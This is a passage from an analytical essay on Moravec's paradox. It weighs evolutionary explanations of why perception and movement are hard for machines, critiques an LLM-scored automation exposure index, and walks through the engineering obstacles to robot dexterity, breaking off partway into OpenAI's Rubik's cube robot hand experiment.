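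Those algorithms have to pass from parent to child through the genome, which is far too small to hold a finished brain. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would fill 100 terabytes. The genome holds only 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion base pairs can be one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record. Erdil's figure of about 400 megabytes is too low, but the correction doesn't affect his argument, since the brain still holds more than 100,000 times as much as the genome.

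Erdil concludes that evolution could not have written skills into the brain connection by connection. It could shape only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person then has to learn the skills. Moravec had noticed the mismatch in 1998, when he compared the human brain to a featureless block of marble that experience carves into a sculpture, but he didn't use it to revise his account of why old skills are hard.

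Erdil also thinks a skill becomes highly optimized only if it is old and has mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction. Natural selection is slow even when the reward is large. Bacteria in a laboratory, for example, can take hundreds of generations to become mostly resistant to an antibiotic. Perception and movement meet both conditions, while general reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but Erdil argues that it faced little selection pressure, because communicating well brings little benefit when the rest of the species does it badly.

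People misjudge how hard tasks are, he says, because they call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well. Strong natural selection on a trait tends to leave people alike in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. People therefore rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, but he thinks "the truth is the exact opposite". He suggests using the gap between ordinary and excellent performers, after equal training, as a rough sign of how soon machines will take over a task.

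This sign is ambiguous because a small gap can have other causes, such as an easy test. Nearly everyone walks well enough to cross a room, but adults differ greatly on a balance beam, even though a gymnast and an untrained adult have the same ancient system for balance. Comparing people with equal training would remove part of that difference, but few studies of everyday skills do so.

Unlike many who cite the paradox, Erdil thinks difficulty for people and difficulty for machines should be correlated, because he believes brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. In his view, natural selection hides the correlation because it gave people much better algorithms for some tasks than for others.

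### Neurons, wiring and first steps

The cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain, seems to support Moravec's argument. Damage to it causes stumbling and loss of coordination, but not paralysis. According to *Functional Outcomes of Cerebellar Malformations*, it makes up about 10% of the human brain's mass and holds about 80% of its neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the cerebral cortex has only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%. These counts are uncertain, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) finds that the evidence allows a total anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even so, the cerebellum's large share of neurons might suggest that most of the brain's machinery goes into movement and that movement is the harder problem.

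That conclusion depends on the cerebellum being an old organ for movement, but only part of it is. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, explain that its older regions control balance, eye movements and limbs, while the newer outer parts connect to areas of the cortex that support thinking and language. These newer parts have grown a great deal in apes and humans. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that the human cerebellum, unfolded, has nearly 80% of the surface area of the cortex, compared with 33% in a macaque monkey.

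The elephant is a better example for Moravec's side. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, and found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that this concentration might reflect special demands of sensing and movement. But neuron share is an odd measure for a follower of Moravec to use, because he preferred volume, and by volume the human cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's computing power.

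Newborn animals are stronger evidence that evolution supplies skills as well as learning ability. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig long, complicated burrows and others dig simple ones, and a pup raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador also doubts that children learn to recognize things from labeled examples, as AlexNet did. One network that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million of them. To collect that many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night.

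Zador starts from the same storage problem as Erdil. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome holds. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that most animal behavior is innate. He argues that the genome can hold rules for making the connections instead of a list of them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can wire a grid of any size. In his account, evolution is a slow outer loop of learning that adjusts the rules over generations, and an animal's own experience is a fast inner loop.

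Short wiring rules can produce a skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits. They trained a much smaller network alongside it to act as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then built a fresh copy of the digit reader using only the small network's rules. Without any training, the copy read 94% of digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

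The rules were 322 times smaller than the network they built. The human genome would have to compress the brain a thousand times more than that, so the experiment shows only that innate skill can survive some compression. Shuvaev and colleagues also expected the compressed networks to learn faster, but on a harder task with color pictures, the networks started ahead and then improved at the ordinary rate. This counts somewhat against Erdil's view that what evolution provided was a better way of learning, though gradual training of a small network is a crude stand-in for evolution.

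Human walking, the case Moravec cared about most, involves a great deal of practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues at New York University filmed infants at play for *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012). Between the ages of 12 and 19 months, the infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which is six hours at that rate. Six months of such days would come to about two and a half million steps and 18,000 falls. With experience, the infants walked farther and fell less.

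According to *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*, however, newborns already make stepping movements if someone holds them upright on a table. The movements seem to vanish within two months, partly because the baby's legs get too fat to lift, and they reappear when something supports the legs' weight.

Colts and children both inherit hundreds of millions of years of selection for movement, but colts walk on their first day and children need about a year. How long ago a skill evolved therefore doesn't tell us how much of it is innate. Moravec's comparison also leaves out practice. Children spend months kicking, crawling and pulling themselves up on furniture before their first steps, so walking is easy for people only in the sense that they don't remember learning it.

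### Reasoning without a body

The evolutionary argument treats reasoning as a recent addition that a machine could have without the older abilities. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan calls the argument "highly dubious". He says reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest. If so, reasoning could have evolved quickly because the older abilities were already in place, and we can infer little from its recent origin about how hard it is to copy.

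Moravec had conceded part of this. In his 1988 passage, he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. In his exchange with Hanson, he wrote that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. But in *ripples and puddles* he compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are easier to make in a shallow pan. On that view, the older abilities interfere with calculation, and an abacus works better without them.

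The two statements fit together if they apply to different kinds of reasoning. Long division needs no knowledge of the world, while planning a dinner party needs a lot. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec observed that intelligence in animals "seems to follow from mobility", and he argued that mobile robots were the most likely route to programming common sense, which the second kind of reasoning needs. In 2019, Zador similarly suggested that AI researchers first aim for the abilities of a mouse, and he thought language and reasoning might be fairly easy to add after that.

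Language models can hold a conversation, answer most everyday questions and prove new theorems without ever having controlled a body. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a body, or a mouse's abilities, before it can reason. It also weakens Narayanan's objection, at least in its simplest form.

A good reply to this objection is that language models learned from text written by people with bodies. Someone who writes that a full cup spills when you tilt it knows this from seeing and handling cups. The models may have picked up the results of these older abilities without having the abilities. If so, reasoning does rest on sensorimotor knowledge, which the models got from human writing.

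*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defends a position between these two. It argues that an intelligent system needs "grounding", a consistent link between its symbols and things outside them, but that either a digital or a physical environment could provide it. Its example is a program that earns money online by selling code and data services and learns from which of them pay. The paper accepts that a feeling for physical objects may require a body, but argues that intelligence doesn't require that feeling. This argument depends on defining intelligence as motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. Someone who thinks ordinary reasoning relies heavily on physical intuition would not accept that definition.

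Language models show that a machine can reason without a body of its own, but they learn from human writing, which includes what people learned through their bodies. They therefore leave open whether reasoning can be separated from the older abilities of perception and movement. A machine that reasoned well about everyday matters without having learned from human writing would settle the question. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, so reasoning is clearly separable from the older abilities in a closed game, but nobody has shown this in an open domain.

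### Does the theory predict anything?

An explanation proposed after the facts are known should also correctly predict something its proposers didn't already know. Communication and language are useful tests because Erdil uses both as examples.

He raises communication as a problem for Moravec because it is very old, yet computers exchange data much faster than people can talk. His second condition, that a skill must have mattered to survival, removes the problem only if communication faced little selection pressure. That is doubtful, since in many species of songbird a male that sings badly may not find a mate. Whether communication is a counterexample also depends on what the word means. If it is measured in bits per second, communication resembles arithmetic, and machines easily outperform people. But Moravec meant something closer to getting along with other people when he put social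 interaction among the highest peaks.

Language poses a different problem, because the theory's signs of difficulty give conflicting predictions about it. Erdil says it is no surprise that fluent chatbots came before capable robots, since language evolved recently. But almost every child masters a first language without lessons, and adults differ much less in ordinary conversation than in chess. By the rule about variation, language should therefore be one of the harder skills to copy. Erdil handles this by placing language between chess and muscle control, which matches the order in which machines succeeded, but he wrote two years after ChatGPT came out, when that order was already known. In 2019, Zador still listed language, along with common sense, as an ability in which neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old.

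Vision fits the theory less well. It is hundreds of millions of years older than language and just as important to survival, but neural networks were labeling photographs well a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. A defender can answer that labeling photographs is only a small part of seeing. Erdil can also explain the order by the amount of data, since he expects machines to master a task sooner when they can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. That is probably right, but if age, importance and data all count and nobody has fixed their weights in advance, the theory can fit almost any order of events.

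The theory also assumes that more time produces better designs. Erdil acknowledges that if evolution found a nearly perfect way of seeing early on, the next few hundred million years would have added little. He takes machines' poor performance on some tasks as a reason to doubt that this happened. But the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance, so the performance isn't independent evidence for this assumption.

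In the essay, Erdil expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be replaced later. He distinguished physical skill from physical presence, so he didn't include teachers or pharmacists in this later group.

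The advances in mathematics during 2026 support one of his forecasts. That forecast was fairly safe, since a week before the essay appeared OpenAI had announced a model that solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2%. The theory also doesn't explain the split that Kapoor and colleagues describe between problems with checkable answers and open-ended research. Proving theorems and choosing research questions are equally recent in evolutionary terms, and talented people stand out at both.

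### Scoring 19,000 work tasks

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics tried to apply Erdil's ideas to the whole US labor market. He took about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had three AI models score each task from 0 to 2 on four questions. A higher score on any question means the task is easier to automate.

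| Score | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV) | Equally trained workers differ a lot |
| Tacit knowledge (TK) | The task needs little know-how that is hard to put into words |
| Data abundance (DA) | Many digital examples exist |
| Algorithmic gap (AG) | The human brain has little natural advantage |

A task's score is the average (PV + TK + DA + AG) / 4. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, if a job has a core task that scores 2, 2, 1 and 2 and a minor task that scores 0, 1, 0 and 0, the tasks average 1.75 and 0.25, so the job scores (2 × 1.75 + 0.25) / 3, or 1.25.

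Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were among the most exposed occupations. Riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters were among the least. Among broad groups, management, technical and scientific jobs ranked at the top, and maintenance, farming and construction at the bottom. Pharmacy technicians also ranked near the top, but the models' ratings differed more for them than for any other job, and Schaal treats the result as a probable error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks and tended to rate any job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed.

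Schaal found that the index correlated at 0.72 with a 2024 index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked people and GPT-4 which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. It was negatively related to three indices from before the era of large language models, including a well-known one by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Schaal takes the agreement with the 2024 index as validation of the method, and the disagreement with the older ones as a sign that the pattern of automation has changed. He describes the results as consistent with Moravec's paradox and its evolutionary explanation.

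The results were almost inevitable, because the instructions to the models contained the theory. They included the statement that "high variance suggests the task hasn't been optimized through evolution" and that such a task may therefore be easier to systematize. They also required a score of 0 on the algorithmic gap for any task that involved significant physical manipulation, with plumbing repair as the example, which leads directly to a low score for construction work. The procedure did not measure how well a machine did any of the tasks, or how much real workers differ at them.

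The correlation of 0.72 doesn't fix this. Both indices rest on opinions about tasks, and language models generated all of those opinions in one index and many in the other. Models trained on much the same text, including many articles about Moravec's paradox, are likely to reflect its assumptions. Schaal also cites a study in which the 2024 index correlated above 0.7 with what people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot for. That study measures behavior, but a chatbot can't do physical work, so any index that puts physical jobs at the bottom would correlate fairly well with Copilot use.

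The negative relation to the older indices is ambiguous too. The new index may correctly predict what AI will do, or the older ones may have measured different technologies, such as industrial robots and conventional software. Comparing one set of forecasts with another can't determine which is more accurate.

Schaal's tacit knowledge score was negatively correlated with the other three scores, which bears on whether difficulty is a single scale. Tasks that looked easy to automate on the other scores, because workers vary or data are plentiful, tended to look hard on tacit knowledge, because they take years of experience. Averaging the four scores gives every job a single number, but the scores rank the jobs differently.

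A proper test would use measurements instead of the models' estimates. Researchers could measure how much equally trained workers differ on a few hundred tasks, publish the ranking, and wait to see which tasks machines learn first. They would have to compare tasks with similar amounts of training data, since differences in data could otherwise produce the same ranking even if evolution played no part.

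## Why physical skill is hard to engineer

Erdil and Schaal both put physical manipulation among the hardest kinds of work to automate, but neither looked closely at what a robot has to do to pick something up. Most five-year-olds can lift an egg without breaking it. For a robot to do the same, its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, has to choose a posture for the arm, compensate for slightly outdated readings, and hold the shell without crushing it. Buttoning a shirt is even harder because cloth bends.

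### Reaching for an egg

A mechanism's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. Placing a hand takes six, three for position and three for orientation. The human arm has seven, with three in the shoulder, one in the elbow and three in the wrist (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025, *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*). The extra one lets you grip the edge of a table and swing your elbow up and down while your hand stays still. The arm can therefore take infinitely many postures for most hand positions and orientations. *Control Architecture for Human-Like Motion With Applications to Articulated Soft Robots* adds that the joints can follow infinitely many paths and that people have more muscles than joints.

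A controller can't find a good posture by trying every possible one. If each of the arm's seven joints could take only ten positions, there would be ten million combinations, and a hand with twenty more joints would bring the total to 10^27. But engineers have had workable methods for decades. They add a second goal, such as keeping clear of obstacles, and compute the posture that best meets it. The seventh joint is then an advantage because it lets the arm reach around things.

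### Working with old information

Delay is a more serious problem, at least for people. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* reports that visual signals take about 30 milliseconds to reach the first visual area of the cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex, which helps guide reaching. Muscles add further delay. In *Spatiotemporal characteristics of muscle patterns for ball catching* (D'Andola, Cesqui and colleagues, 2013), six people caught balls launched from six meters away. Their wrists started moving an average of 171 milliseconds after the launch.

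Suppose the egg rolls off the counter and the controller receives its sensor data 0.15 seconds late. A falling object covers a distance of ½gt², where g is 9.8 meters per second squared, so the egg drops 11 cm before the controller can detect the fall. The error then grows as the egg speeds up. After 0.3 seconds the egg has fallen 44 cm, but the sensor data still places it at 11 cm. A hand sent to that position would miss by 33 cm.

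To put the hand in the right place, the controller has to account for gravity as well as the egg's speed. In the old picture the egg was falling at about 1.5 meters per second. At that speed it would have fallen another 22 cm in the 0.15 seconds since then, but an estimate based on this would be 11 cm too high because the egg kept accelerating.

Noisy readings make prediction harder. If a camera's position measurements can be wrong by 2 mm in either direction and it takes a picture every 10 milliseconds, a speed calculated from two consecutive pictures can be wrong by 0.4 meters per second. A position predicted 0.15 seconds ahead from that speed can be wrong by 6 cm. Averaging over more pictures reduces the noise, but the result is based on older information.

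People seem to predict how a ball will fall. In the catching experiment, muscle activity came in two bursts. The first peaked a little over 200 milliseconds after launch, however long the ball was in the air. The second peaked between 5 and 41 milliseconds before impact on average, whether the flight lasted 550, 650 or 750 milliseconds. The catchers' nerves respond too slowly for them to have timed this second burst by watching the ball arrive. *Watching the Effects of Gravity* reports that people intercept falling objects accurately even when a substantial part of the path is hidden, though they handle other accelerations badly. Even so, D'Andola and colleagues' catchers held on to only 68% of the balls, though they touched nearly all the others.

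Delayed feedback causes errors even when the target is still. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes a controller that keeps pushing a hand forward after the hand has reached its target, because the signal that it has arrived comes late. The hand overshoots, the controller pulls it back too far, and the hand swings back and forth.

Delay is less of a problem for robots than for people. CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* gives typical time limits of 10 to 20 milliseconds for a robot hand's perception and 1 to 5 for control. A dropped egg falls only 3 mm in 25 milliseconds, the sum of the two upper limits. A large neural network can bring the delay back because it needs time to compute each movement. Pei's survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes systems that deal with this by having a slower model choose the action and a fast controller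 beneath it handle contact.

### Gripping without crushing

A one-millimeter error in a finger's position is harmless before the finger touches an egg, but can break the shell after contact. Suppose a pair of hard metal fingers gives way by a hundredth of a millimeter for each newton of force (about the weight of a small apple). Closing them one millimeter too far would squeeze the egg with 100 newtons and crush it. If soft fingertips gave way by one millimeter per newton, the same error would add only one newton. Human hands are soft, which limits the force from such errors before any nerve signal reaches the brain.

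Gripping too lightly is also a mistake. According to *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation*, an object stays put if F_L < μF_G, where F_L is the load pulling it along the skin, F_G is the grip force and μ is the coefficient of friction. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons, so a thumb and finger carry 0.3 newtons each. If μ is 0.5, each must press with more than 0.6 newtons. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* reports that people grip only 10% to 20% harder than the minimum, or about 0.7 newtons here. If the shell is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 1.2 newtons, and an egg held with 0.7 newtons starts to slip.

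People notice very early when an object they are holding starts to slip. In the experiment in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, participants tightened their grip when friction dropped, even though the object had not moved. Small parts of the skin touching the object had begun to slide, and touch receptors detected this.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, describes what happens without those receptors in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. The first time, she needs seven seconds. The second time, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She has the same brain, eyes and joints in both videos, so the difference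 comes from touch. But she still lights the match, so touch makes the task much easier but isn't strictly necessary.

Unlike the egg, a shirt changes shape as it is handled. Six numbers describe where a rigid object is and how it is turned. A rough description of a towel measuring 50 by 80 cm, with a dot every 5 cm, takes 187 dots and 561 coordinates, and could still miss a crease between the dots. One tug changes many of those coordinates at once. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, points out that a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block can lie on only six sides. When someone buttons a shirt, the cloth and fingers also hide the buttonhole just when the button has to go through it.

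### Human and robot hands

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, listed the obstacles facing general-purpose robots in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (September 2026). According to Newman, the human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom and 17,000 touch sensors. He writes that robot hands can match it on individual attributes, but that none comes close on all of them together. Most of his figures are consistent with more specialized sources.

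| | Human hand | Robot hands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 20 to 24 | 6 to 42 as marketed; 20 to 22 independently driven in leading models | Fabisch and colleagues; Pei |
| Finest detail at the fingertip | About 3 mm between two points | 0.03 to 0.1 mm with a camera inside the fingertip | CACM |
| Pinch force | About 70 to 100 newtons | A few dozen newtons per fingertip | CACM |
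| Durability | Heals itself | Ratings of 300,000 to 500,000 grasps for leading products | Pei |

Robot hands no longer lag behind human hands in number of joints. A human hand has 20 degrees of freedom, four for each finger and the thumb, or 24 if the movement of the palm is counted. Newman's maximum for a robot hand is 27 and Pei's is 42, but manufacturers count differently. One widely used hand has twelve moving joints, only six of which can move independently.

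The figure of 17,000 sensors is sound, but it covers only the units that respond to deformation in the hairless skin of the hand. It leaves out the sensors for pain and temperature and those in muscles and tendons. Brooks traces the figure to a review of Johansson's work from 1979, and *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands* gives the same number. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of these units. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* gives roughly the same number per fingertip for the Sharpa Wave, one of the most advanced robot hands. The rest of the hand is harder to cover. A new 21-joint hand from Xiaomi has 1,500 sensors in all, less than a tenth of the human number.

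More sensors don't always help much, though. In a study Pei cites, one robot hand kept 93% of its performance when its touch sensors were cut from 92 to 21. The table's comparison of fine detail also needs care, because the human figure comes from a test of whether people can tell two points from one. Fabisch and colleagues give a figure of about half a millimeter for the receptors that detect texture, but the best robot fingertips resolve even finer detail.

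Durability is a much clearer weakness. Newman writes that no company has made tiny touch sensors that stand up to heavy use, and Fabisch and colleagues list mechanical robustness among the improvements touch sensors need. Pei calls durability "the binding constraint" on robot hands as a whole. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands break after lifting a 5 kg weight about fifty times. Warehouse work takes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so even a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would reach its limit in one to two months. Pei warns against treating this as a replacement schedule, because the ratings and the warehouse work may involve different loads.

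Physical skill is hard to engineer partly because strong motors don't fit inside fingers. Fabisch and colleagues give the power output of muscle as about 500 watts per kilogram and that of electric motors as 100. Hydraulic actuators reach 2,000, but they tend to be bulky or hard to maintain. Gears let a small motor produce more force, but they also make a finger harder to push. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the motor's inertia is effectively 10,000 times larger at the joint, so a knock that would harmlessly bend a human finger can damage a robot's. Many designers put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords, as human tendons do, but the cords stretch, rub and go slack.

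Many tasks don't need a human-like hand. The first winner of Amazon's contest for warehouse picking robots used suction. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simpler mechanisms were enough to turn an object within the hand, although more complex hands could do a wider range of tasks. So a poor hand limits a robot's range of jobs more than its ability to do any one of them.

### The missing records of touch and movement

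Language models could learn from text because people had been writing to one another for centuries, and much of what they wrote was already online. People kept no similar record of physical skills, such as how hard they grip a cup. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model. The largest comparable set of robot data was about one year long.

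The first figure is easy to check. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, has processed about 11 trillion words. Reading those at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take over 80,000 years.

Robot training data has to combine video with motor commands. Most of it comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control through the same task again and again. Goldberg calculates that, at the 2025 rate, collecting as much data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

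The rate of data collection has changed. Pei cites press reports of collections with 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours of data, or about 31 to 57 years. The hours come from people wearing recording devices, so they aren't quite what Goldberg counted. Going from 57 years of data to 100,000 would take about eleven doublings. That could take a decade or much longer, depending on how fast collection grows, but it won't take 100,000 years.

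Time may also be the wrong unit for measuring training data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for less than two years in total, which is not much more than Goldberg's robot data. Yet Scientific American quotes him as saying that the child has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models, because an hour of vision contains far more bytes than an hour of reading. So whether robots are short of data depends on how much they can learn from each hour.

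YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but robots can't easily learn physical skills from it. Goldberg argues that recovering exact three-dimensional movements from flat pictures is extremely difficult. Forces are even harder to recover. A film of a hand holding an egg looks much the same whether the fingers press with 0.7 newtons or 2. Pei reports that, with the same later training, 10,000 hours of data from people wearing gloves helped a robot more than 2 million hours of web video did.

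Brooks makes a broader argument against learning dexterity from video. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to capture each in a useful form. The telephone industry, for example, had learned which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, which people have never been able to record, send and replay. He concludes that companies training humanoid robots on video are collecting the wrong data, and calls the belief that these robots will soon match human dexterity "pure fantasy thinking".

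Other roboticists expect data to be enough. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate on this question that closed a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. The best argument for data is the historical one made by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who has pointed out that general methods using ever more computation beat programs built on human expertise in chess, Go, speech and vision. Goldberg accepts this and expects it to happen in robotics eventually, but he disagrees about how soon and about what to do in the meantime. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* includes a similar prediction that robots will probably need both data and hand-built models, and that it may take decades.

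Goldberg plans to use conventional engineering to get robots working now, and then let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data this way while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is over twenty times as much as the general collection he describes, but it still hasn't produced a general-purpose robot. He explains that a robot needs variety in its tasks, objects and surroundings, and package sorting offers variety mainly in the objects.

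Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Brooks and Goldberg have each founded companies that sell specialized robots, while Figure and Tesla, which Brooks criticizes for relying on video, are selling humanoids. Brooks is persuasive that video alone is not enough. He is less persuasive about data in general, because people can work on ways to record touch. He describes one attempt at MIT, in which a person wears a robot hand parallel to their own and guides it while its sensors record the contact.

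### Why simulation works better for feet than for fingers

Simulation could supply data without physical robots or people. A simulated robot practices in a simulated environment for the equivalent of years and learns a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into the next movement. Engineers then copy the policy to a real machine. Goldberg says this works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects.

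A walking robot is fairly easy to model. Its manufacturer knows the weight and length of every part, and the parts hardly bend. A four-legged robot normally touches only the ground, with its feet, and the ground is usually hard. If the ground is a centimeter higher than expected, the foot lands slightly early and the robot can correct itself on the next step. Engineers can also vary the weight and friction at random during practice, so the policy learns to cope with a range that includes the real values.

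Cloth, by contrast, bends and stretches as it moves. The towel with 187 dots can fold so that any dot touches any other, which gives 17,391 possible pairs, and dots can also touch the fingers and table. Each contact may stick or slide, depending on friction that varies with the weave. Small errors in the contacts, friction, bending or stretching can change where the next fold forms.

An error in simulated friction can make the robot drop even the egg. Suppose the simulator assumes a μ of 0.5 and the policy learns to grip with 0.69 newtons, 15% above the minimum. If the real value is 0.42, holding the egg takes 0.71 newtons, so it falls. The real friction is only 16% lower than the simulated value, a difference that would rarely matter for a foot with the robot's weight pressing on it. A stronger grip would hold the egg but might crush a softer object, such as a raspberry.

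Training only in simulation sometimes works. Pei mentions a robot hand from Sanctuary AI that learned this way to turn a cube with its fingertips. A cube is rigid and its shape is known exactly, so the contacts are much simpler than those of cloth. Researchers can also correct a simulator with measurements from real hardware. In another study Pei cites, a network that predicted the forces in a hand's tendons reduced the gap between simulation and reality by 41%. Such corrections help model the robot's own body, which engineers can measure in advance, but a household robot will keep encountering objects that nobody has measured.

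### Fifty steps in a row

Buttoning a shirt or making an omelet takes many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time and any failure ruins the job, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To finish the job 99% of the time, it could fail only about once in 5,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that a failed step can't be repeated. If the robot always notices a failure and can try once more with the same odds, it fails at a step only once in 2,500 times and completes the job 98% of the time. If only half its failures can be put right, because the rest are irreversible, like dropping an egg, it completes the job 60% of the time. Noticing and undoing mistakes can therefore matter more than the success rate of each attempt.

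One failure can also make the next more likely. A robot that learned by copying people has been trained mostly on examples of tasks going well. Once it lets a sleeve slip, it has few or no examples to copy, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

The same arithmetic applies to long multiplication by hand, proofs and computer programs. But a program can check a line of a proof at once and delete it if it is wrong, while a robot needs good sensors to check its grip and can't repair an egg it has broken.

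In a job that requires 8,000 grasps a day, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time still fails eight times a day. Goldberg's package-sorting robots drop something a few times an hour, and people step in to help. As a rule of thumb, Brooks expects at least ten years from a laboratory demonstration to a machine that works 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine, such as 99.99%. This is a reasonable warning but a weak forecast, because he bases it on long experience rather than a measured trend.

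### Which obstacles would remain

The difficulties described so far come from the robot's body, the data, the learning method and the reliability a job requires. One way to separate these causes is to imagine solving some of them and consider which difficulties would remain.

Physical skill needs both a good body and good control, and perfecting only one would not be enough. Babies have human hands and still take years to learn to button a shirt. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's body, gives a rough idea of which problems a perfect controller would leave unsolved. People can fold towels this way with simple grippers. Holson notes that this needs little force at the wrist, no fingertip sensing and a precision of only 1 to 3 cm. For that task, the robot's body is already good enough, and what remains is learning to control it.

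Operators fail at other tasks. In a study that Pei describes, people using camera-based hand tracking never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. The robot hand may still have been capable of both, because people using a different interface in the same study collected 17 times as many successful demonstrations as people using one of its rivals. Some of the failures came from the link between person and robot, which gave the operator no sense of force.

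The problems of data and learning method are much harder to separate. A robot that learned as efficiently as a child would have little trouble with Goldberg's data gap, and enough data might make up for an inefficient method. Neither more data nor a better method would make fingers last longer or supply touch readings that the hand doesn't take.

Reliability can't be solved separately because it is a standard the other three have to meet. A robot with an excellent policy will still fail when a cord in its finger snaps. How much that matters depends on whether the robot is folding towels at home or working all day in a warehouse.

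"Sensorimotor" therefore covers several different difficulties. Catching a ball mostly requires prediction, and robots have an advantage there because their signals travel faster. Walking requires balance with only a few contacts, which simulators handle well. Buttoning a shirt requires touch, durable fingers and a way to handle cloth. Moravec could group such skills together because he was comparing machines with a one-year-old, who has begun to acquire several of them at once. But a one-year-old can't do up buttons or handle an egg safely. A robot could match the child at everything Moravec had in mind and still be unable to dress itself. Progress in walking gives little reason to expect that robots will soon be able to do up buttons.

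## Experiments with learning robots

Research robots now learn many of their movements, either by trial and error in a simulator or by copying people who steer them. A few experiments with these robots combine a reasoning problem and a movement problem in one task, so they test Moravec's comparison more directly than contrasting a chess program with a toddler does.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

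*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI solved a Rubik's cube. The researchers treated the puzzle as the easy part and used existing software to work out the moves. The hand carried them out by giving the top face a quarter turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

For the main test, the team ran a sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips ten times with each policy. The hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and made the trials easier to set up. The best policy finished the sequence in two trials and got at least halfway in six. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A typical scrambled cube would have been somewhat easier, because almost all of them need fewer than 26 quarter turns.

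The hand relied on a lot of external equipment. It worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips, and sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the cameras had to track the faces' rotation too, in place of those sensors, the hand got halfway in two trials out of ten and never finished, even though the team had trimmed the cube's center stickers to make the faces easier to read.

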